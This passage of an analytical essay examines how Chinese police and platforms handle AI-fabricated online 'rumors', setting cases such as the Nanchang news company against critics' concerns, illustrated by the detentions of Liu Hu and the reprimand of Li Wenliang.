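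Some evidence suggests that detection raises costs. A seller of fake likes and comments complained to Zhou and Sun that prices kept rising because platforms had tightened their controls. The seller had ordered 1,000 comments the day before, and only about 20 had appeared. The seller had a reason to justify high prices, and the complaint concerns fake engagement rather than articles, but the seller had no interest in praising the platforms.

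The platforms' statements don't show whether payments to such accounts fell, because they give no totals for what the platforms paid to accounts they later closed, or for what they recovered. Deletion counts don't show this either, since a post can earn money before anyone deletes it. MLex's *China's financial hub intensifies AI cleanup, penalizes 4,200 accounts* (2026) reports that platforms in Shanghai removed 1.74 million AI-generated posts in about a month. The criminal cases show only that large payments continued after April 2024. One group in Yantai was making 200,000 to 300,000 yuan a month. Rewards did shrink for individual accounts in Shanghai, but only because the accounts were no longer new.

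Since 1 September 2026, new rules have required MCNs to manage their accounts through a registered master account and display the MCN's name on each account's page. The rules also forbid the mass publication of near-identical content. Yang Peng wants platforms to go further and stop basing payments on views alone. For example, platforms could hold back a new account's earnings for several weeks. Officials can usually disprove a false report of an explosion within hours, so the operator would lose both the account and its earnings. Honest writers would still be paid, but later.

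Such a delay would do nothing about fabrication that makes money elsewhere. In another Shanghai case from 2026, a WeChat account used AI to invent a stem-cell treatment for kidney disease and two patients who had supposedly recovered. Police said the account was recruiting patients for hospitals and that its operators may have received a share of what those patients paid.

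## The case against the police approach: the state decides what counts as a rumor

Human rights and press-freedom groups object to the power that Chinese police use against rumors. The category of "rumor" is broad, and the police who investigate a post also decide whether to punish its author. They can therefore punish not only a company that invents a disaster but also a resident who reports a real one or a journalist who accuses an official of corruption.

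Police have detained the journalist Liu Hu twice, both times after Liu accused an official of wrongdoing. The first time, in August 2013, Liu was a reporter for a Guangzhou newspaper and had publicly accused a senior official of dereliction of duty. Police alleged "fabricating and spreading rumors" and released Liu on bail after 364 days, according to Reporters Without Borders, cited in BusinessWorld (2026). On 29 January 2026 Liu and a colleague, Wu Yingjiao, published a WeChat article accusing an official in Sichuan of corruption. Police in Chengdu detained them three days later on suspicion of false accusation and illegal business operations.

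The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2026) saw messages in which an official urged Liu to report the matter to the authorities instead of publishing it. Its Asia-Pacific director, Beh Lih Yi, called the arrests "outrageous and retaliatory". A foreign ministry spokesperson replied that China's judicial organs handle cases according to law. GPS Daily's *Chinese investigative journalist released on bail* reports that police later released both journalists on bail while the investigation continued. None of this shows whether Liu's accusations were true, but in 2013 Liu spent almost a year in detention although no court had ruled that they were false.

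Chinese academics have also discussed who should decide. Slides for a lecture at Renmin University's library raise the questions of who has the authority to confirm a claim, and whether an eyewitness or the official media deserves more trust. The slides include the claim that phone radiation causes brain tumors as an example of the many rumors that nobody can yet verify or disprove. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China published guide to online rumour debunking* (2026), the internet regulator told users in May 2026 to check information against official sources. This advice is of little use when the rumor is about the officials themselves.

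### The 2013 campaign and the Qin Huohuo case

Liu was first detained during a national campaign against online crime. Six days earlier, on 19 August 2013, police had searched Erma, an online marketing company in Beijing, and arrested Qin Zhihui, better known as Qin Huohuo. After a train crash near Wenzhou in 2011, Qin had claimed that the railway ministry would pay 30 million euros in compensation for an Italian victim.

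A Beijing court convicted Qin of defaming several public figures and of breach of the peace, an offence also translated as "picking quarrels and provoking trouble". Li and Hallin (2024), in *Blurring Social Order With Public Sentiment*, explain that the second conviction was for false information that Qin and Erma's founder, Yang Xiuyu, had spread after the crash to promote themselves. The court found that this information had led internet users to question the government's credibility. Qin received three years in prison and Yang four.

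Like the Nanchang company, Erma was a business that used made-up stories to attract attention. But the same campaign also affected people who had not made up stories for profit. In Hebei province, police detained a woman who had written online that she had heard of a murder and asked whether anyone knew the truth.

On 10 September 2013 a judicial interpretation, a binding explanation of how courts should apply a law, extended four existing crimes to online speech. Once a defamatory post has 5,000 views or 500 reposts, the defamation counts as "serious" and can bring up to three years in prison. In *China's new rules for online expression*, Creemers (2013) describes this as an expansion of criminal liability. The thresholds apply to defamation, so they would not decide whether a false report of an explosion was a crime. China Justice Observer lists the interpretation as still valid.

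Sophie Richardson, Human Rights Watch's China director, argued in the group's *China* (2013) that the real targets were whistleblowers and critics. Prosecutors could take over a defamation case if a post harmed the nation's image or had an "adverse social impact". Richardson thought such vague wording would allow the state to jail anyone who exposed official wrongdoing.

Li and Hallin's study supports part of that prediction. They analyzed 554 criminal judgments on defamation and breach of the peace, dated from September 2013 to the end of 2021. In 58 percent of the cases, the supposed victim was an official or belonged to a broad group they classed with the state, including national leaders, martyrs and well-known companies. That share was 83 percent in cases brought by state prosecutors. Courts convicted in 95 percent of the prosecutors' cases, compared with 30 percent of those brought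 by private citizens.

High conviction rates are normal in Chinese criminal courts, so how judges treated truth is more revealing. In citizens' cases, the most common reason for an acquittal was that the statement was true or that nobody could prove it false. In breach-of-the-peace cases, judges gave truth less weight because they did not require falsehood for a conviction. They cared more about how much public attention a post had attracted and whether it might cause disorder.

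But Li and Hallin did not study administrative penalties or the separate crime of inventing a disaster. Only 23 of the 554 judgments concerned people "hyping up" public events or figures, the category closest to the Nanchang business. Their findings are strong evidence about what happens to people who criticize officials but much weaker evidence about what happens to companies that fabricate news.

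### Li Wenliang and the Supreme People's Court

On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, told a WeChat group of former classmates that seven people linked to a local seafood market had SARS, the disease that killed nearly 800 people in 2002 and 2003. He added that doctors had confirmed a coronavirus and were still identifying the type. The illness was Covid-19, so Li's first message correctly warned of a danger even though it named the wrong disease.

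On 3 January police had Li sign a reprimand for making "untrue statements" that seriously disrupted social order. Human Rights in China's *Wuhan Police's Reprimand* contains a full translation. The officers cited the same law that police use against people who invent explosions. Li wrote "Yes" in answer to whether he could stop the illegal behavior, and added a fingerprint. He later caught the virus and died on 7 February.

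While Li was in hospital, the Supreme People's Court published a commentary by one of its judges, Tang Xinghua, on its social media account. Daily FT's *China’s top court rebukes police for virus ‘rumour’ crackdown* (2020) calls the commentary a "highly rare rebuke". Tang wrote that the doctors' information was inaccurate but that the police should have tolerated it, because people who believed the "rumor" might have started wearing masks and avoided the market. Tang also wrote that punishing everything that was not totally accurate was "neither legally necessary nor technically possible" and damaged the government's credibility.

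The commentary was not a ruling, and the court acknowledged that it had no say over the penalties that local police impose, according to South China Morning Post's *Coronavirus ‘rumour’ crackdown by Wuhan police slammed by China’s top court*. The formal correction came on 19 March, eleven weeks after the reprimand and six weeks after Li's death. State investigators concluded that Li had not intended to disturb public order and told the police to revoke the reprimand, China Daily reported. The police apologized and gave a demerit to the deputy head of the station and a warning to another officer, according to CGTN's *Wuhan police apologize for reprimanding doctor who sounded early alarm on COVID-19* (2020).

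Officials can point to this as proof that the system corrects its mistakes, but Li's death had caused national grief, and people punished for less famous posts cannot count on a special investigation. The rumor provision now requires intent, which should protect a doctor who believes a warning is true, although police still penalized Dong for a chatbot's story she had believed.

The case also weakens the argument that false emergencies are easy to identify. In early January 2020 officials could not look up the facts about a new disease, and they were slow to share what they knew. Chinese Human Rights Defenders' *China* (2020) notes that the authorities did not disclose human-to-human transmission until 20 January, and that Wuhan's mayor later said the city had needed permission to release information. A rule that treats every unconfirmed warning as a rumor is most dangerous when officials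 know less than doctors or withhold what they know.

### What the official lists group together

Official lists of typical rumors include both invented disasters and claims about public money, mortality and medicine. The examples below come from a May 2024 notice by the internet regulator that the Xuancheng Public Security Bureau reproduced, from the 2025 list that Sixth Tone covered, and from a police list in Global Times' *Authorities release typical cases in crackdown on online rumors* (2026).

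| Claim | List | Who rejected it | Evidence made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floods in Qinghai killed dozens and left over 1,000 missing | May 2024 | Local police | None beyond the police finding |
| A gunman attacked people at a Nanjing metro station | May 2024 | Police, the metro and a city rumor-refuting platform | Police and the metro had received no such report |
| A giant telescope in Guizhou had become a rubbish dump | May 2024 | Guizhou's rumor-refuting account | The photo showed the collapsed Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico |
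| Foreign firms manage nearly all of China's social security fund | May 2024 | The national rumor-refuting platform, after asking the responsible authorities | None |
| The death rate among people born in the 1980s had reached 5.2 percent by 2024 | 2025 | A Shanghai fact-checking platform and state television | The census cited as the source dated from 2020 |
| People posing as medical staff were abducting others to sell their organs | June 2026 | Police in Hainan | None |
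| A photo showed medical staff harvesting organs | June 2026 | Police in Sichuan | Police said it showed emergency treatment |

The refutation of the telescope story is the most convincing, because anyone can compare the photo with pictures of Arecibo. The claim about the social security fund, which helps pay for pensions, should also have been easy to disprove with a list of the fund's managers. Officials instead announced that the responsible authorities had found it untrue. They may well have been right, but readers had to take the government's word about its own handling of money.

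The Shanghai fact-checkers showed that the census could not support the 5.2 percent figure, but they did not establish the true one. State television suggested that an AI calculation error had produced the claimed number. Police detained three people over the claim and warned six others who had spread it. If the AI error explanation is correct, some of these people may have believed the number.

Both organ-harvesting claims may have been entirely made up, but Global Times gives only the police account. When a couple claimed that staff at a panda conservation center had harvested bone marrow and brain tissue from live pandas, the dispute became a defamation lawsuit. According to Sixth Tone's *How a Panda Rumor Became a Model Defamation Case in China* (2026), the Supreme People's Court has made the case a reference for other judges. A lawsuit gives the accused a chance to contest the evidence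 before a judge decides, whereas the people in the organ-harvesting cases could go to court only after the police had penalized them.

### The authorities' reply

Officials say that police punish fabrication and disruption rather than criticism, and that most penalties are light. In the June 2026 announcement, the cyber police again cited the risk of panic. This defence has some support, since the criminal law includes a disruption test and the penalties of November 2026 were mostly administrative.

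The reasons police gave in June 2026 fit this defence poorly. A man named Huang had made AI videos of people in police uniform to promote a business, and police accused him of undermining their credibility. They said the organ-harvesting photo had defamed medical workers, and that edited videos of supposed scam compounds in Myanmar had a "negative social impact". All of these people may have deceived the public, but damaging an institution's image is different from causing panic over an explosion.

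A case from April 2024, the month the ministry publicized the Nanchang company, is harder to defend. Police in Guangdong detained someone for five days for "spreading false information" after the person shared a video whose caption claimed that local corruption was known as the worst in the country. Freedom House included the case in the bulletin that opens with Yaqiu Wang's *As US Tech Firms Bow to Beijing’s Censorship, Chinese Users Risk Everything* (2024). The caption reads more like an angry exaggeration than a verifiable report. Under the rumor provision, police could also have detained someone for five days for inventing an explosion.

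Light penalties can silence people too. Police never jailed Li Wenliang, but they got him to sign a promise to stop. A short detention is also hard to challenge because it may end before a court hears the case.

Still, some stories that embarrass officials are fabricated for money. The 2025 list included a report that a 65-year-old fruit seller in Jinan faced a fine of over 1.4 million yuan for trading without a license. Local authorities found no record of the case, and police traced the story to a media company in Changsha, in another province, that had used AI to attract clicks. Two employees spent three days in detention. The officials had an interest in denying the story, but if the fine had been real, there would have been a seller and a penalty notice for reporters to find.

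### How far the objection applies to Nanchang

The Nanchang company is among the easiest cases for the authorities. Police alleged that it invented news for profit, and an explosion in Xi'an would have left damage and witnesses. Nobody has suggested that the company was exposing corruption or warning the public. Sixth Tone reports that in a similar case, two people from a media company each received 13 months in prison for an AI video of a huge fire at an industrial zone in Shaoxing.

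In 2013, Human Rights Watch recommended a free press and open debate, so that people could contest rumors. That would help with the claim about the social security fund. It would work more slowly against mass-produced false alarms, which can frighten people before reporters arrive. A narrow penalty for knowingly inventing an emergency is compatible with most of the critics' argument, especially if a judge has to approve any detention.

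The profit motive is a less reliable way to distinguish the company from independent journalists, who also need income. The 2013 interpretation allows prosecutors to bring charges of illegal business operations against people who post information for pay, and police named the same offence when they detained Liu and Wu in 2026. The allegation that the Nanchang company knowingly or carelessly published falsehoods separates it from them, but outsiders can test that allegation only by seeing the articles.

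Almost every fact about the company comes from police or state media, and police summaries can mislead. In January 2020, Wuhan police said that the eight people they had accused of spreading rumors about the new illness had not been warned, only summoned for a talk. But in Li Wenliang's reprimand, the police wrote that they were warning and reprimanding him. If Li was one of the eight, as Human Rights in China's account implies, the police statement was true only in the sense that a reprimand is not a formal penalty.

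Critics depend on the same accounts. Chinese Human Rights Defenders counted 897 people punished for "rumors" about the coronavirus by 30 March 2020, but it took most of the cases from state media and could not verify them independently. The count is evidence of how widely police used the power, but not of how many of the 897 were telling the truth.

Even a report of an explosion is hard to check when people cannot report freely. In October 2026 Civicus Monitor's *China* reported that censors were blocking news and posts about flash floods in Tibet. When officials suppress reports of real disasters, a reader in another city cannot assume that a disaster missing from the news never happened. The police could remove much of the doubt about the Nanchang case by publishing the Xi'an article, the evidence against it and the penalty decision.
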